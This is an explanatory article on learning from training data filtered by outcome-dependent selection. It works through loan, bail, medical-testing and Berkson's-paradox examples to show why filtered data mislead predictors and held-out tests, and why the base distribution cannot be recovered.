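# Learning from filtered training data when selection depends on the outcome

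## What does it mean for training data to be filtered?

Training data are filtered when something about a case determines whether it enters the training set, as often happens. For example, a lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases the defendant before then. The resulting problem is usually called sample selection bias, and statisticians and econometricians studied it long before machine learning researchers took it up. The hard cases are those where selection depends on the outcome the model has to predict, because even unlimited data filtered in the same way would not be enough to determine the correct predictions.

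Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a loan and their files show the same income, job and credit history. If the bank lent to all of them, 300 would default. The bank's loan officers meet the applicants and learn things that are not in the files, which helps them judge who will repay. They accept 90% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would default.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total | Share defaulting |
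|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 630 | 90 | 720 | 12.5% |
| Rejected | 70 | 210 | 280 | 75% |
| All applicants | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |

The bank sees repayment only for applicants in the top row. A model trained on this row will put the risk of an applicant with this file at 12.5%, although the risk among all the people who apply is 30%. Real lenders have the same kind of data. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls consulting for a microlending company where human officers decided on applications and repayment data existed only for approved loans.

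### The base distribution and the filter

Write x for the recorded features of a case and y for its outcome. The base distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of features and outcome before any selection takes place. The filter s(x, y) is the probability, between 0 and 1, that a case with features x and outcome y enters the training set. Together they fix the filtered distribution, from which the training data come:

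q(x, y) = p(x, y) s(x, y) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x, y) s(x, y).

Z is the overall share of cases kept, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one again. Rao (1984), in *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment*, traces the idea behind this formula to a 1934 paper by R. A. Fisher. Rao put it in general form at a 1963 symposium in Montreal. In the loan example, x is the same for everyone, so only y varies. In the base distribution, the probability of default is 0.3 and the probability of repayment is 0.7. The filter keeps defaulters with probability 0.3 and repayers with probability 0.9, so Z is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.72. The filtered probability of default is then 0.09 / 0.72, or 12.5%.

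A predictor needs the probability of the outcome given the features. Let s(x) be the share kept among all cases with features x, whatever their outcome. Then

q(y | x) = p(y | x) × s(x, y) / s(x).

The last fraction is the whole difference between what the training data contain and what the user of the model wants to know.

The deployment distribution is the distribution of cases on which the finished predictor will be used. In the loan example, it is the base distribution, since the bank wants to score everyone who applies. The two can differ, for instance when a hospital adopts a model built on another hospital's patients. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) distinguish error caused by a change of population from error caused by selection in the original data, and a model can have both.

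### Four kinds of selection

Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, sorted filters by what they depend on.

Selection can be independent of both the features and the outcome. This happens when a shop telephones randomly chosen customers and all of them answer. The filter is then a constant, so q equals p, and the only effect is a smaller sample. A bank would have to grant loans at random to get such data.

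Selection can depend only on the features, so that s(x, y) = s(x). Zadrozny's example is a model that uses a place's characteristics to predict whether an animal species lives there. Naturalists visit some regions more than others because they are easier to reach, so more records come from those regions. If the features include whatever made a place easy to reach, then given those features, selection does not depend on whether the species lives there.

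A filter can also depend only on the outcome, so that s(x, y) = s(y). Rao mentions family sizes collected by asking schoolchildren. A family with six children at school has six chances of being included, a family with one has one chance, and a childless couple has none. The sample therefore has the wrong proportions of family sizes, but among families of a given size the features keep their natural proportions. Zadrozny describes this as a change in the base rates of the outcomes. Correction methods exist, but they need the true base rates, or information that reveals them, from outside the filtered sample.

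Finally, selection can depend on both the features and the outcome. Loan officers select this way when applicants' files differ, because they consider income and credit history as well as signs of trouble that are not in the file. According to Zadrozny, nobody can hope to learn the relation between features and outcome from the selected sample in this case, unless further variables control the selection and are recorded for the excluded cases too.

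Selection is outcome-dependent if it still varies with the outcome y when the features x are fixed, whether or not it also varies with x. Zadrozny thought selection on features mattered most for practical classifiers, and advised including in x every variable that affects selection, even those with no bearing on the outcome. This is sound advice when a doctor chooses treatments from a chart, but it helps less when a loan officer relies on an unrecorded impression of the applicant.

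### Why selection on features is the benign case

If selection depends only on x, so that s(x, y) = s(x), the fraction in the formula for q(y | x) equals one, and q(y | x) = p(y | x) for every x that occurs in the data. Suppose the loan officers had accepted a random 72% of applicants with this file. They would again make 720 loans, but 504 of these borrowers would repay and 216 would default. The sample would be as small as before, but it would show the correct default rate of 30%.

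Filtering by features changes their mix in the training data, which affects some learning methods more than others. Zadrozny tested four methods on a standard set of census records, after filtering the training data so that people under 30 were nine times as likely to be included as older people. For logistic regression, which models p(y | x) directly, the gap in error between training on filtered and unfiltered data shrank as the training set grew. For naive Bayes, which multiplies the frequencies of single features as if they were independent, the error when trained on filtered data rose with more examples. Logistic regression's immunity depends on the assumption that the curve it fits has the right shape. If the shape is wrong, the best-fitting curve depends on where the data are dense.

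Even the benign case, selection on features, can harm people. Daskalakis's lecture *Reducing ML Bias using Truncated Statistics* gives the example of face datasets in which most faces are lighter-skinned and male. Training on these datasets gives less weight to errors on other faces, and the classifier makes more of them. Collecting more data or weighting the rare cases more heavily can correct this, because the cases that were included are representative of their kind.

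### How selection can depend on an outcome that nobody has seen

Acceptance depends on default in a statistical sense, even though the default lies a year or two in the future when the officers decide. This dependence can arise from a single unrecorded clue that helps predict default and influences their decisions.

Call the officer's impression u, and let it be simply good or bad. Suppose the officers accept exactly those applicants who make a good impression. Their rule refers to u and to nothing else. Now suppose the impression has some value as a forecast, so that 90% of the people who will repay make a good one and 30% of the people who will default do. Anyone who later sorts the applicants by outcome will find acceptance rates of 90% and 30%, the numbers in the example. In general,

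s(x, y) = Σ P(u | x, y) × P(accept | x, u),

with the sum running over the possible impressions. The outcome does not appear in the officer's rule, P(accept | x, u). It comes in through P(u | x, y), because people who will default tend to make a different impression from people who will not, even when their files agree.

Private information therefore does damage only if the officers act on it and it adds information about the outcome beyond what is in the file. If an officer favours applicants with a firm handshake, the selection is harmless as long as handshakes have nothing to do with repayment. The officers' skill at predicting repayment makes the filter depend on the outcome, and the dependence gets stronger as their skill increases.

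Borrowers can also make selection depend on the outcome. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that a loan is made only if the applicant accepts the offer, and applicants know things about their own prospects that the bank does not. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, list other causes in consumer credit. Staff may overrule the bank's scorecard, a formula that turns an application into a risk score, because of a court judgment against the applicant that is not among the model's features. Or the bank may lose the right to use a feature that an earlier scorecard used, for example after a change in privacy law. The old decisions don't change, but a filter that depended on recorded features now depends on an unrecorded one. Whether selection is outcome-dependent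 therefore depends on both the filter and the list of features.

### Truncation and selective labels

Filtered datasets also differ in how much information they keep about the excluded cases. If the bank keeps the 280 rejected files, it has features for all 1,000 applicants but outcomes for only 720. This is called selective labels, after *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues whose main example is bail. If the bank shreds the rejected files and keeps no count of them, it has 720 complete records and no sign that anyone else applied, which is called truncation.

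Rao's example of truncation comes from genetics. Two parents may both carry the gene for albinism and have no albino child. They look like any other couple, so a geneticist who finds carriers through their albino children cannot count the couples missed. In a half-way case, the number of excluded cases is known, but nothing else about them. Rao gives each situation its own likelihood, which is the probability of the data as a function of the unknown quantities. When m cases are known to have been excluded, the likelihood gains the factor (1 − Z)^m, which constrains Z, the overall share of cases kept. Daskalakis calls the half-way case censoring. The word has a different meaning in survival analysis, the study of the time until a death or a failure. *Efficient Learning of Survival Analysis Models Under Outcome-Dependent Truncation and Censoring* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026)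 uses it for a patient who stays in the data although doctors lose track of him before the event.

An analyst with selective labels knows much more than one with truncated data, because the full set of files shows how common each kind of applicant is and what share of each kind the officers accepted (72% in the example). The files don't show that this 72% comes from accepting 90% of one group and 30% of the other.

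### Missing at random

Selective labels are a missing-data problem, and the standard terms for such problems go back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Values are missing at random if the chance that a value is missing depends only on values that the analyst has observed. Otherwise they are missing not at random. When every file is on record and only outcomes can be missing, they are missing at random if s(x, y) = s(x), which is selection on features. The name misleads many newcomers because the selection can follow a fixed rule. If a bank rejects every applicant below a certain income, for example, outcomes are missing at random, provided income is in the file. If selection depends on neither the features nor the outcome, outcomes are missing completely at random.

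Rubin's condition caught on because it lets an analyst ignore the cause of the missing values and still draw correct conclusions. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) describes it as the weakest simple condition that does so. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) distinguishes Rubin's own version, which concerns only the data set in hand, from later versions that concern every data set the process might have produced. By Rubin's version, a bank that happened to accept everyone has data missing at random, regardless of what its officers intended. The equation s(x, y) = s(x) is a condition of the later, more demanding kind. It fits truncation only loosely, because truncation removes the features of the excluded cases as well as their outcomes.

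Rao describes an analysis that depends entirely on the condition. Archaeologists had dug up skulls from ancient graves in Africa, some whole and some broken. They could measure capacity only in the whole skulls, but could still measure the length, breadth or height of many broken ones. Rao used the whole skulls to estimate how capacity relates to these dimensions, then predicted the capacity of the broken ones. In at least two series, the broken skulls had a larger predicted capacity on average, which suggests that large skulls break more easily and that the average of the whole skulls is too low. The predictions are right if breakage depends on capacity only through the recorded dimensions. If skulls with larger capacity are also more fragile than others of the same length, breadth and height, the predictions are still too low, and the whole skulls can't reveal the error.

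Credit data raise the same doubt. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) analyses a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. The paper treats the other 5,780 outcomes as missing not at random by construction, because the bank declined the applicants it judged most likely to default. That reason is not enough by itself. The bank used a scorecard built from 13 characteristics, and if it followed the scorecard and the analyst has all 13, the outcomes are missing at random no matter how well the scorecard separates good risks from bad. Kozodoi and colleagues likewise say that outcomes are missing at random if the lender uses no information beyond the recorded features, or if all its policy changes are on record. Whether this is true of a bank can't be determined from the data without knowing how the bank made its decisions,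 and Ulichney and Coston accordingly class missingness at random among the assumptions that have no direct test.

### Overlap

Even a filter that ignores the outcome can exclude some kinds of case entirely. If the bank turns away every applicant under 21, and age is in the file, then outcomes are missing at random, but the bank still has no data on how 20-year-olds repay. The equality q(y | x) = p(y | x) doesn't help at an x with no data. The second requirement is therefore overlap (also called positivity), which means that every kind of case the predictor will be used on must have had some chance of entering the training set. Rambachan and colleagues state a strict version, in which s(x) is at least some fixed δ > 0 for almost every x. This rules out kinds of case that are so rare in the training data that any estimate for them is mostly noise.

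Either condition can fail while the other holds. The loan example satisfies overlap, since applicants with this file have a 72% chance of acceptance, but it violates missing at random. The age limit violates overlap but satisfies missing at random. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes both conditions to arrive at a single answer. When a judge sees more than the recorded features, the paper gets only a range of answers, and only for certain measures of error.

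De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, doubt that overlap is often a reasonable assumption when human decisions determine which outcomes are observed. Cases that every judge refuses never get a label. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A model trained on released defendants will still produce risk scores for them, by extrapolating from people charged with other offenses. With selective labels, an analyst can look for such gaps because the refused cases are still in the data. Truncated data omit those cases, so an empty region may mean either that no such people exist or that the filter removed them all.

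Overlap in this sense concerns the features, so a filter can satisfy it and still exclude some outcomes entirely. Zilberstein and colleagues imagine a follow-up study of heart transplants that begins three years after the operations. The study can include patients of every age and condition, but none who died in the first three years, so s(x, y) is zero for every x and every survival time y below three years. In their example, a historical registry that includes the early deaths supplies the missing part of the survival curve.

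## What does a predictor trained on filtered data learn, and why do its tests look fine?

Given enough data, a flexible enough model trained to predict accurate probabilities will learn q(y | x), the frequency of the outcome among the selected cases with features x. For the loan applicants this is 12.5%, which is right for the people the officers accept but too low for applicants as a whole. The filter determines the size of the error and whether the model still ranks applicants correctly.

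### The odds formula

For a yes/no outcome, let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of the filter is easiest to see in odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 30% risk of default is odds of 3/7. To get the odds in the filtered data, take the earlier formula q(y | x) = p(y | x) × s(x, y) / s(x), write it once for y = 1 and once for y = 0, and divide the first by the second. The overall acceptance rate s(x) cancels, which leaves

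q(1 | x) / q(0 | x) = [p(1 | x) / p(0 | x)] × [s(x, 1) / s(x, 0)].

The odds in the training data are the true odds multiplied by a selection ratio, s(x, 1) / s(x, 0). In the loan example the ratio is 0.3 / 0.9, or 1/3. The true odds of 3/7 therefore become 1/7 in the training data, or one default in eight loans (12.5%).

For rejected applicants, the ratio is (1 − s(x, 1)) / (1 − s(x, 0)), or 0.7 / 0.1 = 7. Their odds of default are therefore 3, which is a default rate of 75%. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, use both versions of the ratio for diagnoses that doctors can confirm only in patients they send for testing.

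Only the ratio of the two acceptance rates matters, so a stricter bank's data is not necessarily more misleading. If the officers halved both rates, to 45% and 15%, they would make 360 loans and see 45 defaults, which is again a default rate of 12.5%.

### Selection on the outcome alone

If the filter depends only on the outcome, the selection ratio is the same for every x. With a ratio of 1/3, a true risk of 5% appears as 1.7%, a risk of 30% as 12.5% and a risk of 60% as 33%. These figures are all too low, but they are in the right order. A bank could therefore use the model unchanged to find the riskiest tenth of its applicants, but if it lent to everyone with a predicted risk below 20%, it would be taking on true risks of up to 43%.

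Logistic regression assumes that the logarithm of the odds is a sum, α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ and so on, with one slope β for each feature. Multiplying the odds by a constant c adds log c to the intercept α (about −1.1 when c is 1/3) and leaves the slopes unchanged. The odds ratios, the factors by which the odds change when a feature goes up by one unit, are therefore unchanged too.

Epidemiologists rely on this result in case-control studies. Many diseases are so rare that researchers would have to follow an enormous number of healthy people to see a few hundred fall ill. In a case-control study, they instead compare the histories of people who already have the disease (the cases) with those of a sample of people who don't (the controls). *Unconditional Logistic Regression for Large Strata*, a textbook chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, derives the shift in the intercept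 as log(π₁/π₀), where π₁ and π₀ are the probabilities that a diseased and a healthy person, respectively, enter the study. Typically π₁ is close to one and π₀ is far smaller.

*The Use of Hospital Data* (Kraus, 1954) describes an invented population that can serve as a check. Of its million people, 800 of the 600,200 smokers and 200 of the 399,800 non-smokers have lung cancer. Suppose a study includes half of the people with lung cancer and 0.5% of those without it, regardless of whether they smoke.

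| | Smokers with cancer | Smokers without | Non-smokers with cancer | Non-smokers without | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 800 | 599,400 | 200 | 399,600 | 2.67 |
| Study | 400 | 2,997 | 100 | 1,998 | 2.67 |

In the study almost 12% of the smokers have lung cancer, against 0.13% in the population, so the study is useless for estimating a smoker's risk. It still gives a correct estimate of how much smoking multiplies the odds of lung cancer. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed more generally that researchers can fit a logistic regression to case-control data as if they had followed people forward in time, and still get the right odds ratios and margins of error. The intercept remains wrong unless researchers correct it using the true base rate.

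*Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2011) relates this to a symmetry of the odds ratio, which is the same whether it compares the odds of disease between smokers and non-smokers or the odds of smoking between sick and healthy people. A filter that depends only on the outcome, or only on the features, therefore leaves the odds ratio unchanged.

### When the selection ratio differs between groups

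The case-control result requires that researchers pick people by disease status without regard to exposure. Kraus thought hospital studies of smoking usually met this condition, because smoking is not itself a reason for admission. But he showed that it can fail when the controls are hospital patients with other diseases and smoking causes some of those diseases too. In his example, 1.4% of the smokers without lung cancer are in hospital, against 0.5% of the non-smokers. The study then has 8,392 smokers among its controls instead of 2,997, and the odds ratio falls from 2.67 to 0.95, so the link between smoking and lung cancer disappears.

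Kraus argued that this mistake could hide a true link but not create a false one, because smoking was unlikely to protect people against the control diseases. He therefore considered repeated findings of a link in hospital studies good evidence. His argument is sound if smoking did not protect against those diseases, but he could not have learned that from the hospital samples alone.

A varying selection ratio can also reverse a comparison. Suppose another 1,000 people apply to the bank online, and 200 of them would default. No officer meets these applicants, and the bank accepts 72% of them at random.

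| | Branch applicants | Online applicants |
|---|---|---|
| True default rate | 30% | 20% |
| Accepted among those who would repay | 90% | 72% |
| Accepted among those who would default | 30% | 72% |
| Loans made | 720 | 720 |
| Defaults on these loans | 90 | 144 |
| Default rate in the training data | 12.5% | 20% |

The branch applicants are the riskier group, yet a model trained on the loans will rate them as safer. In a logistic regression, the true slope for applying at a branch is +0.54 and the fitted slope is −0.56. The difference is again log 1/3, but here it affects only one group, so the intercept can't absorb it. If the bank replaced its loan officers with the model and used it to choose 1,000 of the 2,000 applicants, it would lend to all the branch applicants and have 300 defaults, compared with 200 if it lent to the online applicants instead.

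The acceptance rate is 72% in both groups, so it doesn't reveal the problem. The groups differ in how much the bank knew when it decided. In the branch group, officers used their judgement to reject most of the future defaulters, and the model wrongly attributes the resulting drop in defaults to the applicants' files.

The model ranks two groups in the wrong order when their selection ratios differ by a larger factor than their true odds of default. Here the true odds differ by a factor of about 1.7 and the selection ratios by a factor of 3. If the officers had been less perceptive and had accepted 80% of future repayers and 53% of future defaulters, the branch group would show a default rate of 22%. The model would then understate the group's risk but still correctly rank it as the riskier of the two.

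Schubert and colleagues describe a medical version in which the filter makes low-risk cases look dangerous. Doctors use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to look for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction of blood flow to the heart, but some forms of the syndrome can leave the ECG normal. Patients with a normal ECG usually get the definitive invasive test only if something else, such as their symptoms or a blood result, alarms the doctor. Tested patients with normal ECGs can therefore have a high rate of disease, and a model trained on tested patients and given only their ECGs will learn to treat a normal ECG as a sign of danger.

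Schubert and colleagues simulated two kinds of disease to see how strong this effect could be. The risk of visible disease rises from 5% to 35% as a signal in the ECG gets stronger, while hidden disease is unrelated to the ECG. A warning sign outside the ECG appears in 90% of patients with hidden disease and 10% of the others. Doctors test 90% of patients with the warning sign. Among patients without it, they test 5% of those with the weakest ECG signal and 90% of those with the strongest. These settings imply a selection ratio for hidden disease of about 6 at the weakest signal and exactly 1 at the strongest.

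They measured ranking by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5. When 70% of the disease was hidden, the best possible score for tested patients had an AUC of 0.38 among the untested. They calculated this score from the known probabilities, without fitting a model, so more data or a better learner would not have helped. The ranking reversed only when testing was selective and a substantial share of the disease was hidden (more than about 35–40% under these testing rules). They report similar reversals in real patients.

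### Berkson's paradox

The best-known example of an association created by selection comes from Joseph Berkson's 1946 paper *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*. Berkson pointed out that two diseases that are independent in the general population can appear related among hospital patients. The effect is now called Berkson's paradox, fallacy or bias. Snoep, Morabia and colleagues review the history of opinions about it in *A structural approach to Berkson's fallacy* (2014).

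Downey (2022), in *Jumping to Conclusions*, works through a simplified version. In a population of one million, 1% have diabetes and 3% have cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gall bladder, and the two diseases occur independently. The chance of being in the hospital sample is 1% for someone with neither disease, 5% for someone with one, and 9.75% for someone with both. In the sample, 5.7% of patients with diabetes have cholecystitis, compared with 13.4% of those without diabetes, so diabetes appears to protect against cholecystitis.

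The odds formula gives the same figures. The true odds of cholecystitis are 3/97, with or without diabetes. Among people without diabetes, cholecystitis raises the chance of entering the sample from 1% to 5%, a selection ratio of 5. Among people with diabetes, it raises the chance from 5% to 9.75%, a ratio of 1.95. Multiplying the true odds by these ratios gives odds of 15/97 in the sample for people without diabetes, a rate of 13.4%, and 5.85/97 for people with diabetes, a rate of 5.7%.

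Both diseases can put a person in hospital, so being in hospital is what causal-inference researchers call a collider, a common effect of two variables. A patient without cholecystitis must be there for some other reason, which could be diabetes, so among patients the absence of one disease makes the other more likely. Acceptance at the bank is also a collider, because it depends on how someone applies and on the officers' impression. Accepted branch applicants had to make a good impression, while accepted online applicants include people who would have made a bad one. Among borrowers, applying at a branch is therefore correlated with unrecorded signs of reliability.

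Selection can reverse a strong relationship. Downey uses data on about 1,400 young Americans whose verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, a college admission test, have a correlation of 0.73. He imagines a college that admits everyone with a total score of at least 1,320. Among the 95 people who qualify, the correlation is −0.33. If the college used its own students' data to predict mathematics scores from verbal scores, it would predict lower mathematics scores for students with higher verbal scores. The correlation is still 0.69 with a required total of 700 and reaches zero at around 1,200.

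### Why held-out tests give no warning

Developers usually test a model on cases held out of its training. But the bank has outcomes only for the loans it made, so the held-out cases have passed through the same filter as the training cases. If the bank holds out 72 of the 720 loans to branch applicants, it can expect about nine of them to default, which matches the model's prediction of 12.5%. The model therefore appears calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as it predicts.

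The test can also make a bank reject a correct model. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. The expected scores for the branch applicants are as follows.

| | Tested on accepted applicants | Tested on all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicting 12.5% | 0.109 | 0.241 |
| Model predicting 30% | 0.140 | 0.210 |

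A bank that compares the two models on its own loans will choose the wrong one. A larger test set makes the wrong choice more certain. Testing on next year's loans doesn't help either if the same officers approve them in the same way.

Zadrozny pointed out that a test on selected cases estimates the expected loss among selected cases, which usually differs from the loss in the population. She thought selection was a more serious problem for testing than for training, because some learners are immune to selection on features, while an average over test cases never is. The 2021 paper *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* notes that with selective labels, the average loss over the whole population can't be determined without further assumptions. According to Bareinboim and Pearl, even a randomized experiment can't detect selection bias.

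### Which test results carry over

Some performance measures stay accurate under some filters. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated data sets of 10,000 patients and a model that gives each patient's true risk. They then hid some outcomes and compared the model's measured performance with its real performance. Two filters depended only on the features. One kept mostly hard cases, with risks near 50%, and the other kept mostly easy ones. Two other filters depended only on the outcome. One kept patients without the event twice as often as patients with it, and the other did the reverse.

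| | All patients | Mostly hard cases | Mostly easy cases | Fewer events kept | More events kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Predicted risks appear | correct | correct | correct | too high | too low |

When selection depends only on the outcome, the selected people with the event are a random sample of all people with the event, and the same is true of people without it. Selection therefore doesn't change sensitivity, the share of people with the event whom the model flags, or specificity, the share of people without the event whom it leaves unflagged. The AUC doesn't change either, because it compares one group with the other. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the event, does change, because it depends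 on the proportion of people in the sample who have the event.

When selection depends on features, the model stays calibrated but the other measures shift. This result is cleaner in the simulation than it would be in practice, because the simulated model gave every patient the correct probability. Among people with the same score, a real model can overestimate the risk for some and underestimate it for others. A filter on features can change the proportions of these two groups, and so change the calibration.

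The model in the simulation was also fixed in advance. Corbin and colleagues warn that a model fitted to outcome-selected data may look well calibrated on such data even though its risk estimates are wrong for the population, as with the bank's estimate of 12.5%. The model's AUC would still be trustworthy if the filter depended only on the outcome.

When selection depends on both the features and the outcome, none of these measures is guaranteed to carry over to the unfiltered population. A model trained on the branch and online loans has an AUC of 0.57 on held-out loans, slightly better than chance, and 0.43 on all 2,000 applicants, which is worse than chance. Both figures are correct for the groups they were measured on. If the bank used the model only to set interest rates for applicants its officers had already accepted, the deployment distribution would be the filtered one, and all the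 test results would hold as long as the officers kept deciding the same way.

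## Why can no learner separate the base distribution from the filter?

A learner can infer at most the filtered distribution q from the training data. Since q is the base distribution multiplied by the filter and rescaled, different pairs of base distribution and filter can produce the same q, and the data cannot distinguish between them. For example, a low default rate among borrowers could mean that few applicants would default, or that the officers turned away most of those who would.

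### How to build an equivalent pair

Suppose the training data come from q, and someone proposes a base distribution p′ of their own choosing. Give it the filter

s′(x, y) = c × q(x, y) / p′(x, y),

where c is a constant. Multiplying p′ by s′ gives c × q, and rescaling this to sum to one removes c and leaves q. The invented pair therefore produces exactly the same training data as the true pair.

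Because s′ is a probability, c must be small enough that s′ never exceeds 1. Such a c exists whenever the ratio q/p′ stays below some fixed number. This excludes any p′ that makes cases found in the data impossible, or rarer than they are under q by an unlimited factor. If the outcome is yes or no and there are finitely many combinations of features, any p′ that gives every combination of features and outcome a positive probability works.

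Two accounts of the world are observationally equivalent if they give the available data the same probability. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in all equivalent accounts that the analyst's assumptions allow.

The bank that shredded its rejected files has 720 loans with 90 defaults. These records fit the claim that half of all applicants would default. The ratio q/p′ is then 0.125/0.5 = 0.25 for default and 0.875/0.5 = 1.75 for repayment, so c can be at most 1/1.75. At that maximum, the filter accepts everyone who would repay and one in seven of those who would default. In that case 1,260 people would have applied, 630 of each kind, and the officers would have approved 90 of the future defaulters. A default rate of 99% is hard to believe, but it also fits the records, with 63,000 applicants and officers who caught all but 90 of the 62,370 future defaulters.

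If the bank kept the rejected files, it knows the mix of applicants and the share s(x) accepted at each x, and an equivalent pair has to reproduce these too. The candidate must then have the true distribution of features, and its filter is

s′(x, y) = s(x) × q(y | x) / p′(y | x).

This stays at or below 1 if p′(y | x) is at least s(x) × q(y | x) for each outcome, meaning that the candidate implies at least as many cases of each outcome as have already been seen. A default rate of 50% is no longer possible, because only 500 of the 1,000 applicants would repay and 630 already have, but many other rates remain possible.

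The same construction works for outcomes measured on a scale. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) considers scores between 0 and 1 when only accepted scores are recorded. In one world, all scores are equally common and every score is accepted. In the other, high scores are more common, with density 1 + a(2s − 1) for some a between 0 and 1, but low scores are more likely to be accepted, because a score s is accepted with probability (1 − a) / (1 + a(2s − 1)). Accepted scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both worlds. But with a = 0.9, the share of the whole population scoring below 0.9 is 90% in the first world and 81.9% in the second.

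### Two loan worlds with the same records

World A is the running example. In world B, only 125 of the 1,000 applicants would default, and the bank accepts 72% of all applicants at random.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 300 | 125 |
| Accepted among those who would repay | 90% | 72% |
| Accepted among those who would default | 30% | 72% |
| Loans made | 720 | 720 |
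| Defaults on these loans | 90 | 90 |
| Rejected applicants | 280 | 280 |
| Rejected applicants who would have defaulted | 210 | 35 |

The bank could distinguish the worlds using the last row, but it never observes that row. An analyst gets World B by putting p′(default) = 0.125 into the formula above. The ratio q/p′ is then 1 for both outcomes, so the filter accepts everyone at the same rate of 72%.

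The counts in the table are averages. Real counts would vary by chance, but in the same way in both worlds. The bank records each application as a repaid loan (63%), a default (9%) or a rejection (28%), and these percentages are the same in A and B. If applications are independent of each other, every possible set of records therefore has the same probability in both worlds, however many applicants it covers.

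### How large the error must be

Let T be any estimate of the default rate among all applicants, computed from the bank's records. It could come from a simple average, a neural network or a method that nobody has invented yet, and it may involve random choices. Wherever T lands, its distance from 30% and its distance from 12.5% add up to at least 17.5 percentage points, because the two rates are 17.5 points apart:

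|T − 0.30| + |T − 0.125| ≥ 0.175.

The records have the same distribution in both worlds, and so does T. Taking the average over all possible records gives

(expected error in A) + (expected error in B) ≥ 0.175,

so the expected error is at least 8.75 points in one of the two worlds. The number of records appears nowhere in the proof.

A method that ignores the data and always answers 21.25% achieves this bound, with an error of 8.75 points in each world. A well-trained model answers 12.5%, which is correct in world B and wrong by 17.5 points in world A.

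Margins of error don't help either. If a method's range for the default rate is always narrower than 17.5 points, it can never contain both 30% and 12.5%. The records are equally likely in both worlds, so the chance that the range contains the true rate in A and the chance that it does in B add up to at most 100%. A range meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time will therefore contain it at most half the time in at least one of the worlds.

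The bound applies to the worse of the two worlds. An analyst with good reason to believe that one of them is the actual world can do better in that one. The next section covers whether prior beliefs or a preference for simple explanations can provide such a reason.

### Which filters allow recovery

Selection on features is harmless, unlike the selection in world A. In *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) showed how to tell harmless selection from harmful selection when an analyst knows which variables influence which, but not how strongly. They represent this knowledge as a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and add a variable S that equals 1 if a case enters the data and 0 if it doesn't.

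They call P(y | x) s-recoverable if the selected data and the graph together determine it. Formally, for any two distributions P₁ and P₂ compatible with the graph,

P₁(v | S = 1) = P₂(v | S = 1) > 0 must imply P₁(y | x) = P₂(y | x),

where v stands for all the variables other than S. To show that P(y | x) is not s-recoverable, it is enough to find one pair of distributions that agree on the selected data and disagree on P(y | x).

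Their Lemma 1 does this for the graph x → y → S, in which the outcome alone drives selection. Let every variable have two values. In P₁, the outcome y happens with probability 1/2 whatever x is. A case enters the data with probability α if y happened and β if it didn't, where α and β are different. Among the selected cases, the share with the outcome is then

(α/2) / (α/2 + β/2) = α / (α + β).

In P₂, selection is random instead of depending on y, and x and y have the same joint distribution as in the selected cases of P₁. The selected data are therefore the same under both, but P₁(y | x) is 1/2 and P₂(y | x) is α/(α + β). With the loan officers' acceptance rates of 0.3 and 0.9, P₁ gives 50% and P₂ gives 25%. P₂ is compatible with the original graph because an arrow allows an influence without requiring one. World B is constructed from world A in the same way, so its borrowers are a fair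 sample of its applicants.

Theorem 1 in the paper covers every graph. P(y | x) is s-recoverable if and only if the graph separates y from S given x, which means that it guarantees that outcome and selection are independent once x is fixed. If so, q(y | x) = p(y | x), and recovery is immediate. The hard part is showing that nothing else works. In causal inference, an analyst who can't estimate an effect by one standard method sometimes finds another formula that succeeds. Bareinboim and colleagues show that no such detour exists here, by constructing a misleading pair for every way in which outcome and selection can remain connected:

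- The outcome can affect selection directly, as in Lemma 1.
- It can act through intermediate steps, for example if defaults lead to court records and a data supplier leaves out people with court records. In the proof, the disagreement between the two distributions gets smaller with each extra step but never disappears.
- Outcome and selection can share a cause that x does not capture, such as the trait behind the loan officer's impression.
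- They can also become connected because the analyst fixes x.

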